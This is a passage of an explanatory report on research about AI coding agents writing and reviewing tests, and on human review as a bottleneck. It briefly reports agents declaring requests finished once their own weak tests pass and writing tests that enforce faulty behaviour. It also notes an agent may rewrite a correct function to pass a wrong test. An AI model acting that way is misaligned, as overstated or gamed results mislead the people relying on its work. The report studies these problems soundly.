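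Such mistakes matter more when later work depends on them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. The agents carried out each request on top of their earlier work and never learned the hidden test results. They tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7%.

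A request was about twice as likely to fail if the agent was building on broken code. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents each time a request failed verification, and allowed one repair, the average rose to 59%. The message didn't explain what was wrong, but it came from a check the agent hadn't written.

### Can agents test a whole program from its specification?

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write tests for 165 open-source command-line applications. For each application, an agent received a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, and had to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. The researchers then ran the suite on the real program, called the reference program, and on an average of 74 faulty copies that each violated one requirement.

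A test was valid if it passed on the reference program, and only valid tests counted towards the mutation score. The benchmark's own reference tests detected every planted fault, so a perfect score was possible. In a separate task, the agents wrote the applications from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the results.

| Model | Planted faults detected | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own programs | Cost of writing the tests, per application |
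|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The two leading models' tests missed about half of the planted faults, and misunderstanding the specifications can't explain most of those misses. The models wrote programs that did nearly everything the specifications required, and nearly all their tests expected the right results.

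One reason is that the models' test suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites, while Opus wrote only 9% fewer. The models also did worse on longer specifications.

Another reason is that the agents tested the main features but left out combinations of inputs. The specification for ast-grep, a tool that searches code, requires its `run` command to accept several files. One faulty copy ignored every file after the first. Opus tested the command with two files and detected the fault, but Sol used only one file and missed it.

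Some tests used the right input but checked too little of the output. In one test, Opus asked a program for a completion script (a file that lets a command line finish half-typed commands) for a shell called Elvish. The test checked only that the script was long enough and mentioned the program's commands. A faulty copy of the program passed even though it returned a script for Zsh instead.

More reasoning helped Sol detect more faults but cost more. It detected 31.3% of the faults at its low reasoning setting, for $0.45 per application, and 46.5% at a very high setting, for $2.40. Letting Sol run the reference program raised the share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could now check the program's correct behavior, but it still had to decide what to test.

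Combining the test suites from Opus, Gemini and Sol raised the share of faults detected to only 59%, from 54% for Opus alone. If the three models had missed faults independently, the combined suites would have detected roughly 82%. Models from different companies therefore seem to overlook many of the same situations.

Models would probably detect a larger share of ordinary bugs than of the benchmark's faults, because ordinary bugs often break several things at once. Egashira and colleagues designed the faults to be narrow, and 73% of them caused exactly one reference test to fail. But the benchmark also gives models specifications that are more complete than those of most projects, which makes testing easier. For 30 applications with extensive documentation by their developers, the researchers gave Sol that documentation instead, and its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

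Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in the table, including Claude Opus 5.5, but no TestSuiteBench scores for them seem to have been published by early December 2026.

### Do agents that write tests solve more tasks?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found little sign in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified that agents that write tests solve more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 created them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

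These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them. They encouraged two models to write test files and told the other two not to:

| Model | New instruction | Change in tasks solved, out of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | −5 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | −13 | −49.0% |
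| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | −9 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, nor was Gemini's change in tokens. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved before.

The results don't show that tests are useless. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and models that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests. SWE-bench's hidden tests also accept some wrong patches, so if an agent's own test led it to fix a fault that the hidden tests don't cover, the fix wouldn't raise its score.

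Many of the test files also mainly printed values instead of checking them. In the tasks that Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of 20 print statements and five assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. All five models with enough test files to compare wrote more print statements than assertions.

For example, an agent investigating the lost cent might write `print(split_bill(1000, 3))` and see 333, 333, 333. That can help it find the fault, but the file will never fail, even if the fault returns. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how agents debug, but little about the value of tests that a team keeps.

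### Agent-written tests in open-source projects

Two studies from 2026 examine tests that agents contributed to real projects. *Beyond Test Presence* compared about 180,000 agent-written files with 25,000 human-written ones, and its main results look fairly good for agents. About 85% of the agents' assertions checked something specific, such as an exact value, compared with 88% of the human-written ones. Zero appeared as a test input in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the human-written files.

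The comparison is unreliable, however. The study used a program that searched Python code for certain names, and it recognised assertions in only 7% of the human-written files and 16% of the agents'. It couldn't properly read tests for pytest, a popular testing tool that uses a plain `assert`. The study concludes that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertion strength.

The same problem affects its finding on clarity. The program couldn't classify 11.6% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of people's, and the study suggests that agents often misspell or invent the names of checks. But the unclassified group also includes the plain `assert`, which is clear to a Python programmer.

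The program also found no negative numbers in either group's inputs. Python represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1, and the program apparently searched only for a single value of −1. The study's plan was to check for flakiness by running suspicious tests 100 times each, but it reports no results from this check.

*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) studied ten TypeScript projects, chosen because agents had added many tests to them. The agents' tests typically had two assertions, compared with one in tests written by people. More assertions can make a test more thorough, but they can also make it harder to see what went wrong when the test fails.

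Yoshimoto and colleagues report that agents' tests raised code coverage about as much as people's tests did. They could measure this in only three projects, with 59 test-adding commits by agents, and the average changes in coverage were all under a quarter of a percentage point. In one of the three, people's tests raised coverage of alternative paths through the code much more than agents' tests did. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests check for the right results.

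Planted faults give better evidence. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed in 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' tests detected about 68% of the faults, but the other test suites in the comparison also detected most of those. Only about 5% of all the planted faults were detected by the agents' tests and missed by the other suites.

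### A separate tester that sees only the specification

One remedy is to have a second agent write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code or the first agent's conversation. The second agent may still misread the specification, but it can't copy a mistake from the code.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small web services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Another copy of Sonnet then wrote tests from the specification alone. In a further set-up, the tester could add more tests after seeing the code and up to six planted faults that its earlier tests had missed. The researchers measured how many of another 46 planted faults each suite detected:

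| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that built the service | 85.1% |
| A separate copy of Sonnet, from the specification | 90.6% |
| A separate copy of Sonnet, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The gain came from situations that the builder had handled correctly but hadn't tested. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated request from the same user, even if they had logged out and in again, so that it wouldn't charge them twice. The builder's code did this in every run, but its tests never checked it, so they would have missed a later change that broke it.

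Separate testers also noticed gaps in the specification. They raised at least one open question in 91% of the runs, such as whether a payment request could have a blank label. For the bill app, the question might be who pays the leftover cent. Shukla and colleagues' testing agent also starts from the requirements, and it keeps its rules in a plain-language list that a reviewer can check without reading the tests or the code.

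The study by Sion and April is small. Using a separate tester made no difference on the equipment service, where both copies of Sonnet detected the same 14 of 15 faults. Sonnet also built every service correctly, so the study couldn't show whether a separate tester catches shared misreadings. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues is better evidence on that point because it used models' real mistakes.

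It is less clear whether the tester should be a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share blind spots, but doesn't measure this. In the table above, GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder, although it may have been a weaker tester. A different model would help most when the builder's model tends to misread a request in a particular way, but Sonnet didn't misread these specifications.

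Separate tests can also be wrong. After Sion and April corrected an error in their testing program, fewer than 1% of the tests in the best set-up expected something the specification didn't require. But if a team blocks a change whenever any test fails, a single wrong test can block a correct change. With 100 tests and an error rate of 0.7%, the chance of at least one wrong test is about 50%. In the study, the best set-up would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, so someone has to settle disputes between the builder and the tester.

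Asking a second agent to judge the finished code seems to work much less well. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review correct and incorrect changes made by agents, and let the models write and run tests. Overall, the models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the incorrect changes, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

### Showing an agent the faults its tests miss

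A separate tester can still overlook important cases, and planted faults can reveal them. In the earlier example, a test that splits 900 cents among three people missed a planted fault that changed `share + 1` to `share`. A tool can prompt an agent with that fault to write a test that passes on the original function and fails on the altered one, such as one that splits 1000 cents.

Meta used this method in late 2024. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a written concern, such as a past privacy bug. A language model plants similar faults in other parts of the code, and the system keeps those that the existing tests miss. The model then tries to write tests that detect them.

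Some planted changes, such as writing `1 + share` instead of `share + 1`, make no difference to what a program does, so no test could detect them. Meta's system removes the obvious cases with simpler checks, then uses the model to judge whether each remaining altered version behaves differently from the original.

The system examined 10,795 pieces of code and planted 9,095 faults that the existing tests did not catch. It judged 4,660 of these to be real changes in behaviour and produced 571 new tests. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 executed no new lines of code, so keeping only tests that raised coverage would have discarded nearly half of them.

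The system used Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old, and produced a test for only about one in eight of the faults it tried to cover. Newer agents do much better. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, the original tests detected 61% of 1,688 planted faults. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 then saw the undetected faults and wrote more tests, which raised the figure to 96%. The same faults guided and graded the new tests, so the result partly measures how well agents follow directions. The agents also had a correct solution to work from.

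A tool can also choose new faults in response to the tests. In *Test vs Mutant* (2026), one agent writes tests while another plants faults where earlier ones went undetected or where no test runs the code. Agents seldom plant faults unprompted. On TestSuiteBench, Claude Opus 5 tried it for only 33 of the 165 applications, and the other models did so even less.

The method assumes that the current code is right, so it can't reveal a misreading shared by the code and its tests. For example, the test for the faulty `split_bill` expects `total // n`. It fails if a tool changes the function to return one share too many, or to return the remainder instead of the quotient, so its mutation score is 100%. Asking for more tests that pass on the current code would make matters worse, because the tool would discard any test that fails on that code, including one that correctly expects the shares of a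 $10.00 bill to add up to $10.00.

The expected results therefore have to come from the request. The agents in *LoLBench* could use a planted fault to decide what to test, but each new test had to check an outcome stated in the written proposal for the change.

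## What if the tests take as long to review as the code?

Suppose an agent adds tips to the bill app with 100 lines of code and 400 lines of tests. At an assumed 10 lines a minute, a reviewer needs 10 minutes to read the code and 40 to read the tests, so reading the tests instead of the code takes four times as long.

Suppose also that a developer would need 60 minutes to make this change by hand, that instructing the agent takes 5 minutes, and that the agent is right nine times in ten. By the break-even formula, delegating saves time only if instructing and checking together take less than 54 minutes. The total stays well under that limit if the developer reads only the code, but reading the tests too brings it to 55 minutes, so working alone would be slightly faster.

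When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the user also has to check whether the tests match the request. Wang and colleagues call this "a lateral shift, not reduction, in cognitive load". They still see value in tests that record a requirement once and save people from checking it again. In this example, reviewers recover the 40 minutes once the tests have spared them four 10-minute readings of later changes. They never recover that time on a script that someone runs once and deletes.

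Many reviewers seem to pay little attention to tests. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six large projects before and after they adopted GitHub's system for running tests automatically. The median number of review comments on tests, in pull requests that included them, was zero after adoption. Reviewers may have read some of the tests without commenting. But a 2018 study that Sun and colleagues set out to replicate found that test files were at least as likely to contain defects as other files.

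### What makes tests hard to review

The 2018 study also included interviews with 12 developers, who found tests hard to review because they lacked context and had trouble moving between a test and the code it tested. Many downloaded the change to see what the tests did.

Set-up code is part of the problem. A test of splitting a tip may need 35 lines to create a restaurant, three accounts, a bill and a database before the one line that compares the result with an expected value. A reviewer who has read all that can easily miss that the last line checks only that there are three shares, not their amounts. Set-up shared by several tests may also be in another file.

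Tests can also replace real components with mocks, which are stand-ins that behave as the test tells them to. Here is an example:

```python
def test_receipt_shares():
    with patch("app.split_bill", return_value=[334, 333, 333]):
        assert receipt_shares(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]
```

The second line replaces `split_bill` with a mock that always returns the right shares. If `receipt_shares` just passes them on, the test succeeds even when the real `split_bill` loses a cent. The reviewer has to notice the replacement and work out what the test still checks.

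Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They detected mocks by searching for words such as "mock" and "stub", so the study doesn't show how many were unnecessary. Mocks are often useful for replacing a slow or unpredictable service, but a test that uses one is reliable only while the mock matches the real component.

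Expected values that the agent copied from the program's output are harder to spot, because the test looks normal. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three scientific and data-processing projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had a model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

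Most of the other tests made no difference either way. A reviewer would have to find roughly 8 to 17 harmful tests in every 100, all of which pass. These figures apply only to changes that contain a fault, so the share among all generated tests would be lower. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests still enforced their fault. Whoever fixes the fault then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

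Letting a model run its tests doesn't reliably solve this. In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from running the tests helps models write tests that work, but has mixed effects on whether the expected results are right. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of about 200 developers also found it difficult to spot problems in agents' code that looked plausible.

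Near-duplicate tests take up more of the reviewer's time. Tests that split 900 cents among 3 people, 1200 among 4 and 1500 among 5 can't detect a lost cent because all three bills divide evenly, even though the tests look thorough. A reviewer who starts to skim may also miss the one test that is different.

Finally, a change may mix new tests with edits to old ones. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing with Coding Agents* that adding a test is fairly self-contained, while changing or deleting one requires understanding what it checked and why that should change. They compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, controlling for the project and the size of the change. When an agent was involved, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times as high, the odds of modifying existing tests were about a quarter lower, and the odds of deleting them were 23%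 to 49% lower. Reviewers can therefore miss the few edits that need the most thought among the many additions.

A reviewer who reads only the edits in a pull request won't see tests that should have changed but didn't. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour.

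### A short test can hide a decision

The property test of `split_bill` contains this line:

```python
assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The test requires that no two people's shares differ by more than a cent. It takes a few seconds to read and sounds fair, but it is wrong if the app's owner wants the first person to pay all the odd cents. Under that rule, a $10.01 bill among three people splits into 335, 333 and 333 cents. The first share is two cents larger than the others, so a correct function fails the test, and the agent may rewrite the function to make it pass. In a group of 20, the first person could owe up to 19 cents more than everyone else.

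Looking at a few results may not reveal the disagreement, because the two policies differ only when at least two cents are left over.

A programmer can confirm that the line limits the difference to one cent, but someone who knows what the owner wants has to approve that limit. When a colleague wrote the code, a reviewer can ask them about it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing complicated logic, found that 70.9% of respondents ask for clarification when a person wrote the code, compared with 50.0% when an AI wrote it. The person who prompted the agent may not know why it chose a particular rule.

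### What happens when people review tests

One way to reduce the reading is to ask people about individual tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which does this. A model writes several versions of a function and some possible tests. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time to approve or reject, then discards every version that conflicts with the answer.

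Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each programmer did three tasks, and in each had to find the one correct function among five suggestions. In one task, they saw only the functions. In another, they first approved or rejected two tests. In the third, they had to supply the expected results for two tests. The researchers varied which method went with which task.

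| Method | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approve or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply two expected results | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

People gave significantly more correct answers when they approved or rejected tests than when they saw only the functions. The gain from supplying results wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. People reported significantly less mental load with both methods.

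People also made mistakes about the tests. One test asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had suggested it. When someone gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards the correct function.

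The experiment supports asking people about a few well-chosen tests, but not handing them a 400-line file. The researchers had made sure that each test ruled out one or two of the five functions.

*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared AI that writes tests with AI that only suggests what to test. Eighteen students tested two small Java programs. Ten could use any general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The other eight used TestCompass, which finds code that the tests don't execute and describes a behaviour to test, but leaves the student to write the test.

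| | General assistant | TestCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written, first program | 28.3 | 12.0 |
| Tests written, second program | 27.6 | 17.9 |
| Planted faults detected, first program | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Planted faults detected, second program | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| Time spent, first program | 34 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time spent, second program | 30 minutes | 42 minutes |

Only the difference in the number of tests for the second program was statistically significant. The students with TestCompass gave a reviewer far fewer tests to read, but with so few participants, the study can't rule out that using TestCompass reduces the number of faults detected. Total effort may not fall, because for the second program, a reviewer who needs a minute per test would save about 10 minutes, but the students with TestCompass took 12 minutes longer to produce their tests.

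The general assistants also seemed to make students less likely to check their work. Only half of the students who used one ran their tests or looked at the results for the first program, compared with seven of the eight who used TestCompass.

For *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman watched 12 students test two short functions with help from ChatGPT, then interviewed them. Several felt less responsible for tests they hadn't written themselves and were more inclined to accept them without much thought. They also complained of duplicates and of tests that passed without really checking anything. One generated test expected the initials of "HelloWorld" to be "HW", although the function treats it as a single word, and the student had to correct the expected value to "H". The sessions took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5, so the complaints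 about quality are out of date, but the weaker sense of responsibility may persist with newer models because it came from not having written the tests.

People may still check an AI's work when they don't feel responsible for it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five experiments based on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Participants accepted fewer wrong AI answers when an explanation made the mistake easier to see, or when a correct answer was worth more to them. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% of people said a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check an AI's answer. None of this research involved code review, but it suggests making wrong tests easy to spot and telling reviewers which tests protect real money.

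### Ways to make tests quicker to review

**Tables of inputs and expected results.** If the 400 lines of tests consist of 40 tests that all follow the same steps, the agent can write those steps once and put the data in a table. The tests of `split_bill` might become:

| Total in cents | Diners | Expected shares |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | 300, 300, 300 |
| 1000 | 3 | 334, 333, 333 |
| 1001 | 3 | 334, 334, 333 |
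| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 0 |

Duplicates are easy to see in this form. If each of the 40 rows takes 15 seconds to review and the 20 lines of shared steps take two minutes, the whole review takes 12 minutes instead of 40. Someone who reads code still has to check the shared steps, and someone who knows the intent has to check the expected shares.

**Properties.** A few rules can replace most of the rows. The three rules for `split_bill` take less than a minute to read, but a person has to approve each one, as the one-cent limit shows. Someone should also check which inputs the generator produces. A few rows, such as the $10.01 bill, are still useful because the owner can judge an amount more easily than a formula.

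A reviewer can read a list of deliberately planted faults that no test detected, instead of reading every test to look for gaps. Suppose a tool reverses the order of the shares that `split_bill` returns. All three rules still hold, so no test fails and the fault goes on the list. The reviewer then has to decide whether it matters who pays the odd cents. Fang and colleagues cite a classroom study in which hints about missed faults slightly but significantly improved students' ability to detect such faults. But the list won't reveal wrong expected values, so a person still has to check those.

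The agent can put changed and deleted tests in their own pull request, with each old expected result beside the new one. In a conversion from dollars to cents, hundreds of expected amounts may change, but nearly all of them should be 100 times larger. A program can confirm this and list the exceptions. A person needs to find out why an exception occurred, such as $3.34 becoming 333, and decide whether each deleted test was no longer needed.

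Some teams limit the size of pull requests. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) describes colleagues who won't review one with 500 lines or more. The tips change has 500 lines of code and tests, so it would be just over that limit. Splitting it would make each part easier to follow but wouldn't reduce the total reading.

**Questions where the request is ambiguous.** An agent can write several versions of a function and ask about an input on which they disagree. TiCoder runs each possible test on every version and gives the test this score:

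score = smaller group ÷ larger group

The two groups are the versions that pass the test and the versions that fail it. A score of 1 means that the test splits the versions in half, so either answer eliminates half of them. Suppose an agent has written four versions of `split_bill`:

| Version | 900 cents among 3 | 1000 cents among 3 | 1001 cents among 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the odd cents | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 333 | 333, 333, 333 |
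| Gives one each to the first people | 300, 300, 300 | 334, 333, 333 | 334, 334, 333 |
| Gives all of them to the first person | 300, 300, 300 | 334, 333, 333 | 335, 333, 333 |
| Gives one each to the last people | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 334 | 333, 334, 334 |

Asking about the 900-cent bill doesn't help, because all four versions agree and the score is 0. Asking whether a 1000-cent bill should be split into 334, 333 and 333 scores 1, since two versions pass and two fail. If the owner approves that split, a question about the 1001-cent bill separates the remaining two versions, so the owner can choose one with two answers and without reading any code.

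Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated users who always answered correctly. On one set of short programming problems, GPT-4's top-ranked solution was correct for 67% of problems before any questions, 82% after one question and only 84% after five.

The questions can only cover possibilities the agent has thought of. If the owner wants whoever paid the restaurant to cover the odd cents, none of the four versions is right. The owner therefore needs a way to reject all the options or skip a question. Fakhoury and colleagues consider the skip option essential, because a guess can eliminate the correct version.

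Wang and colleagues suggest **displays suited to the task**, such as visual previews and interactive summaries, especially for people who don't program. Many people already check code this way. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientific programming, 52.8% of respondents described running the code to check it, 16.2% looked at a plot or other picture it produced, and only 2.8% mentioned a test suite. For the tips change, the agent could show the receipt page for five different bills side by side. A person still has to know what the page should look like, and the pictures don't show whether the database holds the same amounts.

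The way a display shows uncertainty can affect which answers people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing how uncertain an AI was about its answer. When the display rated the answer as a whole, people reported checking 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones on the internet. When it marked individual words or parts of words, they didn't check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also mentions the risk that a display leaves out what the reviewer needs.

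The time savings in these examples are calculated rather than measured. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* leaves it to future research to determine which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written pull requests.

### When it is cheaper to build the change yourself

If a table cuts the test review for the tips change to 12 minutes and the review still catches as many mistakes, delegating takes 33 minutes on average. That includes 5 minutes for instructions, 10 for reading the code and 6 for occasionally redoing the work. With the original 400 lines of tests, delegating takes 61 minutes, compared with 60 for making the change by hand. If the developer could make the change in 40 minutes by working closely with the agent and approving each decision, that would be faster than delegating with the long tests but slower than delegating with the table.

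For very small changes, even short tests may take too long to review. In the earlier example, a developer who delegated `split_bill` had 11 minutes left for checking after writing the instructions, but a 120-line test file would take 12 minutes to review. The developer could ask for a four-row table instead, or write the function by hand.

Other tests are hard to shorten because the expected results are as difficult to work out as the code. Suppose the app has to settle a month of shared bills among 12 friends with as few payments as possible. Checking that everyone ends up with the right balance is much easier than checking that no shorter list of payments would do. A table of expected results doesn't help if nobody can tell whether they are right. Huang and colleagues similarly assume in their model of delegation that a quick check catches obvious errors, while a deeper one may require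 redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. A developer who builds the feature does this deeper reasoning while building it.

Sometimes the available reviewer can't judge the tests. Fakhoury and colleagues expect their method to break down when tests need complicated testing frameworks that the user can't follow. The same problem arises when the person who knows the intent is away, or when the team is still working out what it wants. If the owner needs to try three versions of the tips page before choosing one, detailed tests of the first two are wasted effort. Building the page in small steps with the agent lets the owner decide along the way, and the team can add tests once the design is settled.

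A reviewer can also reject an AI-written pull request until a person explains the change or implements it, as some respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* do.

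## Is human review the bottleneck, and can automated checks replace it?

Suppose the bill app's reviewers can check 100 changes a week, and the team's agents start proposing 130. The backlog grows by 30 changes a week until the team finds more reviewers, slows the agents down, reads less carefully or lets some changes through unread. Records of developers' work suggest that many teams have this problem, but people disagree about how best to solve it.

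### More code, but few more releases

Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. If it takes 30% of the time and an agent makes it instant, the other 70% remains, so the team gets only about 1.4 times as much done.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain reaches finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that work alongside the developer, or agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

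| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The last column counts only work that agents submitted themselves, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. These agents can't publish a release.

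People often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could exaggerate the gains. Demirer and colleagues therefore made a similar comparison for Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of agents. Agents also tend to write longer code for the same task, which may explain part of the 741% increase, but not why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%.

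The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, just as extra bicycle frames don't produce more bicycles without extra wheels. At high values, one can largely replace the other. The researchers estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code helps little unless somebody also does more of the later work.

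The model also implies a ceiling. In the fitted version, 1% more output from one stage initially raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. But if the human work stays the same, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the next stage's output by no more than

(1 − 0.75)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

which is a gain of 59%. The exponent is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 − 1).

Demirer and colleagues fitted these values to autocomplete alone, because it affects only the writing stage, and they call the result suggestive. Agents working alongside developers raised the number of files, commits and pull requests far more than the model predicted. The agents probably help with those stages directly, so the ceiling doesn't apply to them in the same way, and the bottleneck may move as agents take on more of the work.

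The researchers infer from this pattern that people are the bottleneck, but they didn't measure how long reviews took. Between a pull request and a release, a team also has to test and package the software and decide when to publish it. A release may also contain more changes than before, which a count of releases doesn't show.

Faster review wouldn't guarantee that anyone uses the resulting software, either. Until early 2025, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps were released each month. In April 2026, there were about 100,000. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't increase.

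### Slower reviews inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence about review. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, to compare companies that adopted AI tools at different times. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but didn't significantly raise the number of finished tasks. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions more often.

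A November version covers 655 firms and includes data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its main estimates:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% |

The last figure is only borderline significant. It also exceeds the 12% upper limit that Chen and Stratton gave in August, so it may change again as more data come in. Dubach cites similar figures from more than 10,000 developers, among whom teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them.

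Chen and Stratton estimate that, as the firms moved people towards review, the work spent on writing code fell by 22.7% and the work spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams would start approving changes without real scrutiny, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now thinks reviewers are catching faulty code and sending it back, and that the delay is therefore a sign that review works.

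That is a reasonable interpretation, but others also fit the data. In a post about a preliminary version of the paper, Jellyfish suggests that developers may spend the time they save on extra testing or on tidying old code, and that companies may give agents mostly low-risk work. Woodruff also points out that companies that pay to track their engineers are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

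Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Chen and Stratton also simulated software output over the next five years. In their simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present speed. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions.

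### Do reviewers read less carefully?

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from that answer.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. But only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. And 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote.

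Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so something else probably caused the change. Developers working with agents also wrote much longer pull request descriptions and tested slightly more.

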